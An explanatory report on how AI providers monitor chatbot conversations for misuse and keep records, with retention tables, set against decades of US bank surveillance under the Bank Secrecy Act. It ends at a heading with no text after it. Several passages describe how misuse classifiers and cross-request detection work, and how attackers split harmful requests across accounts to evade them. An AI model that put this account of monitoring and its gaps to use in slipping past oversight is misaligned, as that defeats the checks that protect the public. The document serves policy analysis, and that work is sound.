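# Monitoring AI Conversations for Misuse While Keeping Them Confidential: Lessons from Bank Surveillance

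## How AI providers record and review conversations

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their makers' computers, not the user's. What a person types (the prompt) goes to a data center, where a large language model computes a reply (the output) that is sent back to the user. The company that runs the model therefore holds every conversation for at least the seconds it takes to answer, and it usually keeps a copy for weeks or longer. It does this partly for safety, because some people try to use these models to write malware, commit fraud or plan violence. Providers look for them through misuse monitoring, in which software or people check prompts and outputs for signs that someone is using a model to cause harm.

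The conversations that AI providers monitor for misuse also contain medical worries, draft contracts and unreleased source code. Users want these kept private, and many companies have a legal duty to do so. Banks face a similar conflict. Since 1970, the US Bank Secrecy Act has required them to keep records of their customers and report certain transactions to the government. Banks therefore have half a century of experience monitoring their own customers for crime, while AI providers have only a few years, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

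OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Each company offers its models in two main ways. Consumers use an app or a website. Businesses often connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface). For example, a hospital's note-taking program might send the prompts. The rules on storing conversations differ a good deal between the two.

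### One request, step by step

A chatbot may refuse a harmful request, such as one for a program that collects saved passwords from other people's browsers, because its developer trained it to. Monitoring is a separate system that examines the same text. It starts with classifiers, which are models that label a prompt, an output or a series of requests as likely harmful or not. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Both companies also use hash matching, in which software reduces an uploaded image to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of known child sexual abuse images.

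If a classifier flags the password request as likely misuse, some consequences follow within seconds. Anthropic's system can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives before the user's words, to steer the reply away from working malware. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. On ChatGPT, a flag usually leads to a warning or a block, and in rare, egregious cases to a ban, as OpenAI explains in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

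The classifier doesn't need a stored record, because it runs while the computer is handling the request, and the provider could discard everything a moment later. The steps that follow do need a log. By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for API use whether or not anything looked wrong, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Google has different logging policies for its two programming services. According to Google's *Additional usage policies*, it retains all prompts and outputs on the Gemini Developer API for a set period. For most Gemini models on Google Cloud, Google may log a customer's prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity that calls for investigation.

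Software can compare logged requests to find misuse that is visible only across several requests, sessions or accounts. This is called cross-request detection. For example, four hundred requests from one account for social media biographies, each in a different voice, may be the start of an influence operation, even though any one of them would look harmless. Anthropic's main tool for this is hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. The company has applied it to possible cyberattacks and to computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Reviewers then examine the users whose summaries raise concerns, and Anthropic takes action if they confirm a violation. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and check their own data against outside reports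 of attacks.

Human review comes late in the process. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. A teacher preparing a class on computer security, for example, could send the same password request as a thief. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find a violation.

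Providers then act against the user's account. For the Gemini API, Google starts by emailing to ask about the use, then can temporarily limit or suspend access, and closes the account as a last resort. When OpenAI bans a user, it also bans their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

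Safety reviewers usually read a conversation because it has been flagged. OpenAI says that in its work against child abuse material, experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers will therefore mostly miss any misuse that the classifiers miss, unless another user reports it or an investigator finds it another way.

### What providers store, and why

A conversation can leave three kinds of record: content, metadata and application state. Content is the text and any files. Metadata is information about the content, such as which account sent a message, when it was sent, and whether a classifier gave it a high score for malware. Application state is the data a product needs to keep working, such as the saved chats in a user's history or a document that a program will need again later.

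An AI provider can store the same text in two places for different lengths of time. When a company's software calls OpenAI's Responses API in its default setting, OpenAI keeps the text in its abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days and the response as application state for at least 30 days. If the software uses the Conversations feature, OpenAI keeps the content until the customer deletes it. Google also has logs that belong to developers and are for their own use. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these logs are separate from its abuse monitoring logs and are on by default for one widely used type of call in projects created since October 26, 2026.

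According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, if the company's classifiers flag a business customer's chat, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. From the third year on, Anthropic may therefore have the scores without the conversation needed to check whether the flag was correct.

Providers keep records of conversations for safety, product features and training new models, and a setting that governs one purpose often doesn't affect the others. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still logs that data to look for abuse. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, and OpenAI doesn't train on them while they remain temporary. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days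 for safety.

Google's consumer app follows the same pattern. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops Google from training on a user's future chats, except those sent in as feedback. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google still stores those chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers to protect its users and the public. When the setting is on, reviewers also read some chats to judge the quality of the answers. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from their activity.

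AI providers may store conversations much longer when they are used for training. If a Claude user lets Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

### Retention periods

The retention period is how long a provider stores prompts and outputs before deleting them. Business customers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic require approval for ZDR, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists which features qualify. To get ZDR on Google Cloud, customers have to combine several settings and contract terms, which Google lists in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

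The dates in the table are those on which each policy stood as described. A dash means that the policy sets no specific period.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged content | Classifier scores | Policy as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer accounts** | | | | |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or legal obligations require it | – | Nov 18, 2026 |
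| Anthropic: Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years with permission to train | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years | July 10, 2026 |
| Google: Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours for temporary chats or with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years after human review | – | July 15, 2026 |
| **Standard business API** | | | | |
| OpenAI: API abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm | Up to 30 days, in the same logs | Nov 23, 2026 |
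| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years | June 8, 2026 |
| Google: Gemini Developer API | 55 days | – | – | May 18, 2026 |
| Google: Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No abuse log | Up to 90 days | – | Nov 23, 2026 |
| **Zero data retention** | | | | |
| OpenAI: API | None | Suspected child abuse images, for manual review | – | Nov 23, 2026 |
| Anthropic: API | None | Up to 2 years | Retained, no specific period | Nov 2, 2026 |
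| Google: Google Cloud | None, with the right settings | None, if the contract exempts the customer | – | Oct 30, 2026 |

These retention periods are less comparable than they look because they cover different prompts. Google Cloud's 90 days is the second-longest fixed period for abuse logs on any standard API, after Anthropic's two years, but it applies only to prompts that a classifier has flagged, while OpenAI's 30 days applies to nearly everything. Google's right to log prompts also depends on the contract. It covers customers who use Google Cloud under its online terms, but those with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default.

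Anthropic's API documentation says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models. But for its standard terms, the documentation refers readers to the policy for business customers, which promises deletion within 30 days. A customer without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement should assume the 30-day period applies.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has stored every prompt and output of its powerful "Covered Models" for 30 days, both on its own platform and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By default, this overrides zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it does this because some attacks only become visible across many requests. The Covered Models so far are the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos series, most recently the 5.2 versions, which Anthropic designated on November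 9. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

Google Cloud likewise logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use models it classifies as "Advanced AI", including these Claude models and OpenAI's recent GPT series. Some providers exempt approved projects.

Business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule. The dispute became a competitive issue in August, when OpenAI previewed a monitoring system designed to work without such retention (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic has since given eligible customers temporary zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models for internal business applications. In November it opened a public beta of a system that leaves the stored data with the customer (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining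 your data*, 2026).

### What "zero" leaves out

Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI promises not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. However, US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that a classifier marks as suspected material for manual review and reporting, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI scans every image and file that customers submit through the main endpoints.

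Other legal duties can override ZDR. Anthropic reserves the right to keep whatever the law requires, and a court can order a provider to preserve chats it would otherwise delete, as one ordered OpenAI to do in its litigation with The New York Times.

Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years even when the customer has ZDR, while OpenAI's ordinary ZDR terms make no such exception for text. This is a large difference for a law firm, because under Anthropic's terms a single false positive (a flag on legitimate activity) can cause a conversation that should have been deleted immediately to be kept for up to two years. However, OpenAI can declare particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then retain what its classifiers flag and have people read it.

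Anthropic does not ordinarily store the inputs and outputs of customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's systems also send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity when they detect a risk in ZDR traffic.

The exception to ZDR that customers are most likely to trigger by accident covers product features that have to store data. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (large sets of requests that it processes in the background) for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Its API accepts these requests from ZDR customers without an error and applies the feature's own retention period to the data, so a programmer can take data outside their employer's ZDR agreement with one line of code.

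Google logs queries and context for up to three days when an answer draws on Google Search, and prompts and outputs for 30 days when it draws on Google Maps. Customers cannot turn off either kind of logging. Gemini models on Google Cloud also cache data for up to 24 hours to speed up replies, in some cases on disk, unless the customer disables caching.

Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. For customers with a Master Agreement, it describes these logs as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards because they sit inside the customer's own cloud environment and no human at Google has the right to review them. This arrangement may satisfy a customer's lawyers, but it still allows conversations to be stored.

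OpenAI also offers a less strict arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs, with the same exception for suspected child abuse images. Unlike ZDR, it lets the main endpoints save responses as application state, so customers can still use features that depend on stored conversations.

### Why companies are in a different position

A consumer who confides in a chatbot mostly risks their own secrets and can decide whether the answer is worth the risk, but a company mostly handles other people's secrets. Hospitals include patients' records in their prompts and law firms include details of clients' cases, and those patients and clients usually haven't chosen which AI provider holds a copy.

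A company that has promised to protect its customers' data must get matching contractual promises from every supplier that handles it. In OpenAI's data processing terms of February 2024, OpenAI is a "Data Processor", which handles personal data on the customer's behalf and according to its written instructions. The same terms list abuse monitoring among the purposes the customer agrees to. Under European data protection law (the GDPR), the customer remains responsible for personal data after giving it to a processor. *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, published by The Next Web, notes that storage at the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

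Lawyers and doctors also owe professional secrecy, and a reviewer at an AI company is outside that relationship, however discreet. US law protects trade secrets only as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, so a manufacturer has to be able to justify leaving its designs on someone else's server. Nvidia and Palantir are among the firms that have reportedly restricted their use of advanced models over privacy (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*).

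OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that mandatory retention conflicts with many organizations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI was selling a product in competition with Anthropic at the time, but Anthropic also made concessions on this point. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company developed its alternative with more than 100 customers in finance, health care, law and other sectors.

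Still, some duties of confidentiality allow storage, most clearly the one under US health privacy law (HIPAA). A provider that handles patient data for a hospital signs a business associate agreement, which binds it to protect the data. Anthropic tells customers with such an agreement that they do not also need ZDR, because the HIPAA arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. Anthropic also blocks most features that the agreement does not cover, which it does not do under its ZDR arrangement. OpenAI also accepts patient data under some configurations in which it retains content.

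Many regulated customers seem to object mainly to outsiders reviewing their records. Anthropic, as quoted by TechRadar, said these customers told it that "the person doing that review needs to be one of their own". OpenAI already leaves some of this work to companies that choose Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. These companies are responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of them.

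## What bank surveillance requires and what it has produced

AI providers mostly decide for themselves what to record, what to look for and when to call the police. US banks lost most of that freedom in 1970, when Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which limits secrecy despite its name. Congress worried that investigators were losing evidence because some large banks had stopped photographing every check, and that Americans were hiding money in secret foreign accounts. The Act lets the Treasury decide which records banks must keep and which transactions they must report. A Treasury bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), collects the reports. About 335,000 institutions and other filers, including banks, casinos and money transmitters, now send them, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

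### From a new account to a report

When a man opens an account for his car wash, the bank must collect his name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, and verify his identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who own or control it. It must keep records of the account, generally for five years, even if nothing about the customer looks wrong. These include account statements and records of every transfer of $3,000 or more. Bank examiners check for these records under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the regulators' common manual.

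Banks must file some reports even when they suspect nothing. If a customer brings in more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) that names the customer and describes the transaction. The bank must also add up smaller amounts from the same day, even if the customer used different branches, as the IRS (2026) explains in a defense of these reports. The Treasury has never raised the threshold, which would have reached about $73,000 by 2023 if it had kept pace with prices since 1972.

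The owner could avoid a CTR by depositing $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday. Splitting deposits for that purpose is a crime called structuring, and banks look for it. The FFIEC manual describes filters that list cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or a run of $3,000 transactions that adds up to $30,000 over 15 days. Large banks usually run software across all their accounts that compares each customer's activity with their past behavior and with similar businesses. The software produces an alert when something looks unusual, much as a classifier flags a conversation at an AI company. A teller's referral or a police inquiry can also prompt a review.

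An investigator at the bank then looks for an innocent explanation, such as the owner having sold a van for cash. If the investigator finds none, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN. The federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), applies to transactions of at least $5,000. The bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the Act's requirements. It must also file, even if it cannot name a crime, when it knows of no reasonable explanation for a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer.

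The bank has 30 days to file a SAR after it detects the facts that call for one, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, it must also telephone the police. It must keep a copy of the SAR and the supporting evidence for five years, and give that evidence to law enforcement on request, without a subpoena.

No one at the bank may tell the car wash owner about the report. If a party to a court case subpoenas it, the bank must refuse to hand it over and must inform FinCEN. The owner therefore can't correct a mistake in the report, although he may notice the consequences if the bank closes his account. He can't sue over the report either, because federal law protects the bank from civil liability to anyone for filing it or keeping it secret. The protection also covers reports the bank files voluntarily.

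Banks that fail to file required reports face large fines. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties across three cases. Nearly all of it came from TD Bank, which had left most of its transactions out of its automated monitoring.

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can also ask FinCEN to send the names of suspects to financial institutions, which search their records for matches. These searches start with a suspect, whereas SARs come from banks' monitoring of all their customers. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 section 314(a) requests covering 6,883 people or organizations, and the institutions returned 64,259 matches.

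### Why the Supreme Court allowed it

A California bank, a bankers' association, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union soon challenged the Act. They argued mainly that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three.

The challengers argued that when a bank copied checks on government orders, it was acting as the government's agent and seizing its customers' papers. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the bank was itself a party to every transaction it recorded, and that many banks had kept such records voluntarily. He also concluded that keeping a record was not itself a search, because the government could obtain the record only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena.

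That second answer doesn't apply to reports, which go to the government without legal process. For these, the majority relied on how narrow the requirements were. The domestic rule covered only abnormally large cash transactions, and businesses have no unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret. Rehnquist wrote of the reports on foreign dealings that "the information sought is about commerce, not literature". The Court left open whether domestic cash reports violate customers' rights, because none of the depositors had claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000.

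Two of the six justices in the majority, whose votes the government needed for that majority, had reservations. Lewis Powell, joined by Harry Blackmun, wrote that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. The Court has not ruled on SARs, which took their present form in a 1996 FinCEN rule. These reports contain much more than a cash total, because they include the bank's own account of why a customer looks suspicious.

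William Douglas dissented, arguing that anyone who saw a person's checks could learn who his doctors, lawyers and political allies were, and what he read. Douglas wrote that the Court would not hesitate to strike down a law that made telephone companies record every call for any federal agency to use, and he thought a checking account could reveal as much as those calls.

Two years later the Court considered access to bank records. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had served subpoenas on two banks for the account records of a suspect, Mitch Miller. The banks handed over copies of his checks and deposit slips without telling him. Miller argued that the government had got around the Fourth Amendment by first making the banks copy his papers and then demanding the copies.

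In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a depositor could not expect privacy in the contents of his bank records. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that the documents were the banks' business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed. Checks were "not confidential communications but negotiable instruments", and Miller had voluntarily shown them to bank employees. A depositor takes the risk that whoever he confides in will pass the information to the government. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, applies even if the depositor shared the information for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it to itself.

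Congress softened the result in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, so that customers can object. The act exempts SARs from this requirement.

### What the reports yield

US filings have risen slowly in recent years. The totals below are FinCEN's, for fiscal years that end in September.

| Fiscal year | SARs | CTRs |
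|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Other published totals are lower. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The difference is probably because the 4.1 million covers only original reports, as Butler points out in *More SARs, not better ones*. Corrections and updates on continuing activity add about 20 percent, which would bring the total close to the figure in the table.

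Ten filers produced about 45 percent of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. The average community bank files fewer than one a week. A rise in the national total may therefore reflect decisions at two or three large companies, even if crime has not changed.

The best-known evidence on how banks produce these reports is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks. It surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, police or prosecutors followed up on a median of 4 percent of SARs. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to follow-up from law enforcement.

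The Institute was lobbying for lighter rules, and its measure of success misses cases where an investigator reads a SAR in FinCEN's database and uses it without contacting the bank. The 4 percent is therefore a minimum for how often the reports are useful. The step from alerts to SARs doesn't depend on the police, and the banks themselves judged that 96 percent of the alerts did not merit a report.

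The same 19 institutions employed more than 14,000 people on this work and on enforcing sanctions, and spent about $2.4 billion that year. In 1974, Douglas complained that the Act would cost banks more than $6 million a year. For a 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the accounts of 11 banks. Compliance cost about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

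GAO also reported in December 2024 that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search tool to access only about 5 percent of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. This leaves out agencies that search copies of the data in their own systems, which is a serious omission because federal agencies with that kind of access made 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches FinCEN counted in fiscal 2025. But a search can be a computer checking a list of names, so the total doesn't show that people are reading the reports.

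McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, says that no one reads 99.99 percent of SARs. He gives no source, and the figure is hard to believe because it would mean that only about 480 SARs are read each year, while the 19 banks in the 2018 survey alone seem to have received inquiries about thousands. He is more broadly concerned that AI could now read every SAR, which would change what the database can be used for.

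European results look similar. *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, used figures from national authorities and found that about 10 percent of suspicious transaction reports led to further investigation, a share that had not changed since 2006. The figure combines very different reporting systems. Britain and the Netherlands received about 65 percent of the reports, and Dutch institutions report "unusual" transactions, a lower standard than suspicion. As in the American survey, the figure may leave out reports that helped with a case years later.

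In a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol compared the criminal money that authorities confiscate with estimates of all the money that crime generates. He concluded that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Neither ratio is precise, because no one can measure the total proceeds of crime and Pol had to extrapolate the costs from surveys. He also measures success only by money recovered, so imprisoning a drug trafficker whose savings stay hidden doesn't count. But even if the true share were ten times his estimate, it would still be below 1 percent.

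### What investigators gain

The strongest case for the reports comes from IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch of the US tax agency that pursues tax crime and money laundering. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 88.6 percent of the investigations the branch opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one report under the Act on the main suspect, and 79.7 percent had at least one suspicious activity report (SAR) on the main suspect. But only 11.7 percent of investigations started from a report.

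The gap between 88.6 and 11.7 percent is the main argument for keeping old reports. Suppose a bank files a SAR on the car wash owner in 2022 and no one follows up. Three years later, an informant names him as a launderer. Agents search the database and find the old report, with his account numbers and the names of people he paid. This SAR would count as a failure under the Bank Policy Institute's measure, even though it may have saved the agents months of work.

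Such reports may also matter mainly in combination. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 440 per case, in 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards. Those were showpiece cases, but they help explain how reports can be valuable to an investigation even if few are useful on their own.

However, the 88.6 percent doesn't show that the reports made a difference in most of those cases. Filers send in about 26 million SARs and CTRs a year, many of them about ordinary businesses that handle cash, and the IRS often investigates people who run such businesses. The IRS doesn't publish the share of similar people who were never investigated but also have a report on file, which is needed to judge how much a match means. Among refund fraud investigations, 99 percent had a report on the main suspect, compared with 63 percent for employment tax evasion, which suggests that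 bank reports are more informative about some crimes than others.

Other agencies also use the data. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it could tie to reports under the Act, and 2,795 were convicted. The reports were linked to 47.6 percent of active investigations in its organized crime and drug program and 15.1 percent of those in international terrorism. In GAO's 2020 study, 72 percent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In FinCEN's own survey, about nine in ten of the roughly 1,400 respondents called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results.

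The money recovered is modest next to the cost. The IRS says its cases that used the reports led to about $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution to victims from fiscal 2023 to 2025. Together, that is less than half of what 19 banks spent in one year. But these figures cover only one agency, and the cases also led to prison sentences averaging 42 months.

Defenders also point to deterrence. A criminal who knows that a bank will report a suitcase of cash has to split it up, recruit helpers or pay a professional launderer, and each of these costs money and creates witnesses. Structuring is some evidence for this, since nobody would split deposits if the reports didn't worry them. But a launderer who avoids banks may use cryptocurrency or an underground network instead. Nobody has a good estimate of how much crime the system prevents. Pol's calculation leaves out deterrence,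 so it could understate the system's value by a wide margin.

### The crying wolf problem

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, offers an explanation for why banks file so many reports when so few alerts and reports lead anywhere. In his model, a bank monitors transactions and decides which to report, and the government decides which reports to investigate. The bank is never sure whether a transaction is criminal. It also can't convey everything it knows in a report, so the government has trouble telling strong suspicions from weak ones. The government fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that later turns out to be laundering.

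A simplified version shows how the incentive works. Let *p* be the probability, in the bank's view, that a transaction is criminal. Let *q* be the chance that such a crime comes to light, *F* the fine for having stayed silent and *c* the cost of filing a report. Silence costs the bank *p* × *q* × *F* on average, so it files whenever

*p* > *c* / (*q* × *F*).

Suppose a report costs $500 to file, a crime has a one in ten chance of coming to light, and the fine for not reporting it is $1 million. The bank then reports anything it thinks has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent. With a high enough fine, the bank reports everything, and the government learns nothing from receiving a report. The bank also has less reason to examine its customers carefully, because it will file whatever it finds.

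Higher fines therefore help up to a point and then do harm. With no fine, a bank has little reason to look for crime or report it. Takáts recommended lowering excessive fines and suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them hold back the weakest ones. He noted that the number of SARs in the US had risen sharply while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. That fits the model, although prosecutions depend on many other things, including what prosecutors choose to pursue.

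Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-money laundering program, described the same incentive to Butler: "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much". All the serious penalties he knows of were for missing or late reports. Richards also expects AI agents that investigate alerts and draft reports to increase the number of filings over the next few years. The same increase follows from the formula, because AI reduces *c*, the cost of filing, which lowers the level of suspicion at which a bank reports.

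The model assumes that extra reports make the useful ones harder to find. That was a safe assumption when people had to read the reports, but it is weaker for a database that investigators search by name. An agent looking up the car wash owner isn't slowed down by millions of reports on other people. Over-reporting does the most harm when investigators use SARs to find new leads, and it harms the innocent customers in the database however the reports are used.

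### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators now accept much of this criticism. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies issued guidance on SARs that made some defensive habits unnecessary. Banks do not have to file just because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000, and they do not have to document each decision not to file. The guidance also relaxed expectations about repeat reports on the same customer.

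In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, not yet final, that would let institutions move resources from routine compliance to their riskiest customers and activities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an institution with an established program would face major supervisory action only for "significant or systemic" failures, and bank supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before acting. The proposal also encourages the use of AI. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, issued a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026).

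In Takáts's terms, the April proposal would reduce the expected fine for missing a single report, which should lead banks to file fewer weak ones. But a bank would still pay nothing for filing a needless report. If AI also cuts the cost of filing, the total number of reports could still rise.

Other changes reduce what the government collects. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently ended a requirement that US companies report their owners to the agency. It has also delayed until 2028 the requirement that investment advisers file SARs. It withdrew a 2020 plan to lower the threshold at which institutions must record identifying details for cross-border transfers, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported. In November, it proposed to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from identifying a company's owners again each time the company opens another account.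 The same proposal states that banks may ask for more information about owners when the risk warrants it, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, a figure that Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* repeats from the bureau's annual review. Investigators have resisted at least one further cut. While the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) was under debate, the IRS published a defense of the reports, stressing that nearly half the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 involved a suspect with a CTR for less than $20,000. Doubling the threshold would have eliminated those CTRs, though many of the same suspects may also have had suspicious activity reports (SARs) or larger CTRs.

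### How far the comparison with AI goes

Banks and AI providers both monitor very large numbers of legitimate customers to find a few criminals. Both start with software and leave the harder judgments to people. The criminals also adapt in similar ways. A hacker may divide an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, much as a launderer divides cash into deposits of $9,500.

Banks and AI companies examine very different material. A payment record shows an amount, a date and two parties, and the bank has to guess the purpose. A prompt often states the purpose, and if someone asks for working ransomware, the request is itself much of the evidence. The share of bank alerts that became suspicious activity reports (SARs), 4 percent, is therefore a poor guide to what share of an AI classifier's flags would be correct. Prompts can still be hard to judge, because a user can lie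 about why they want something and a novelist may describe a poisoning in detail.

Conversations also reveal much more than payments do, which weakens the legal comparison. Part of the reasoning in *Shultz* applies easily to AI providers, since a provider writes half of each conversation and is therefore at least as much a party to it as a bank is to a check. But a chat about a marriage or an illness is hardly "commerce", and it looks much more like a confidential communication than Miller's deposit slips did. The Court in *Miller* also expressly left aside legal privileges such as attorney-client privilege, which matters to law firms that put case files into a chatbot.

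More recent decisions have narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) applies to AI the factors that courts have drawn from *Carpenter*. Two of them support protecting AI conversations, which can be deeply revealing and involve a vast number of people. The argument for protection is weakest on whether collection is "inescapable and automatic", since people choose to type a question, but he expects that to change as AI becomes part of ordinary software. He concludes that a law requiring AI companies to keep records might need stronger safeguards than the bank rules had in 1974.

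Banks also monitor under a legal duty, while AI providers mostly follow their own policies, with the main exception being their duty to report child sexual abuse material. A bank must keep its records for five years, whereas OpenAI chooses to keep most API logs for 30 days and could change that. An AI provider can tell a user that it has flagged a conversation and let the user appeal, but a bank can do neither with a SAR. As long as no regulator fines AI companies for failing to report misuse, they have less reason than banks to over-report, though bad publicity after an attack could have a similar effect. If lawmakers copied the bank rules for AI, as some people propose, they would give AI companies the same incentive to over-report as well as the same record-keeping duties.

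Finally, an AI provider can stop the misuse it detects, because a classifier can block a reply in seconds without the police reading anything. A bank's SAR may arrive a month after the money has moved, and it achieves nothing until an investigator uses it. The low follow-up rates in banking are therefore weak evidence of how well blocking would work. FinCEN's results suggest that speed matters in finance too. Its Rapid Response Program, which tries to freeze stolen money soon after a fraud, received reports of $362.6 million in losses in fiscal 2025. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million to victims within the year.

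Blocking works only on misuse that the provider recognizes while it is happening. When an attack becomes visible only weeks later, an AI company, much like a bank, needs to have kept the records and needs someone to go back and read them.

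## Four views on who should keep AI conversations

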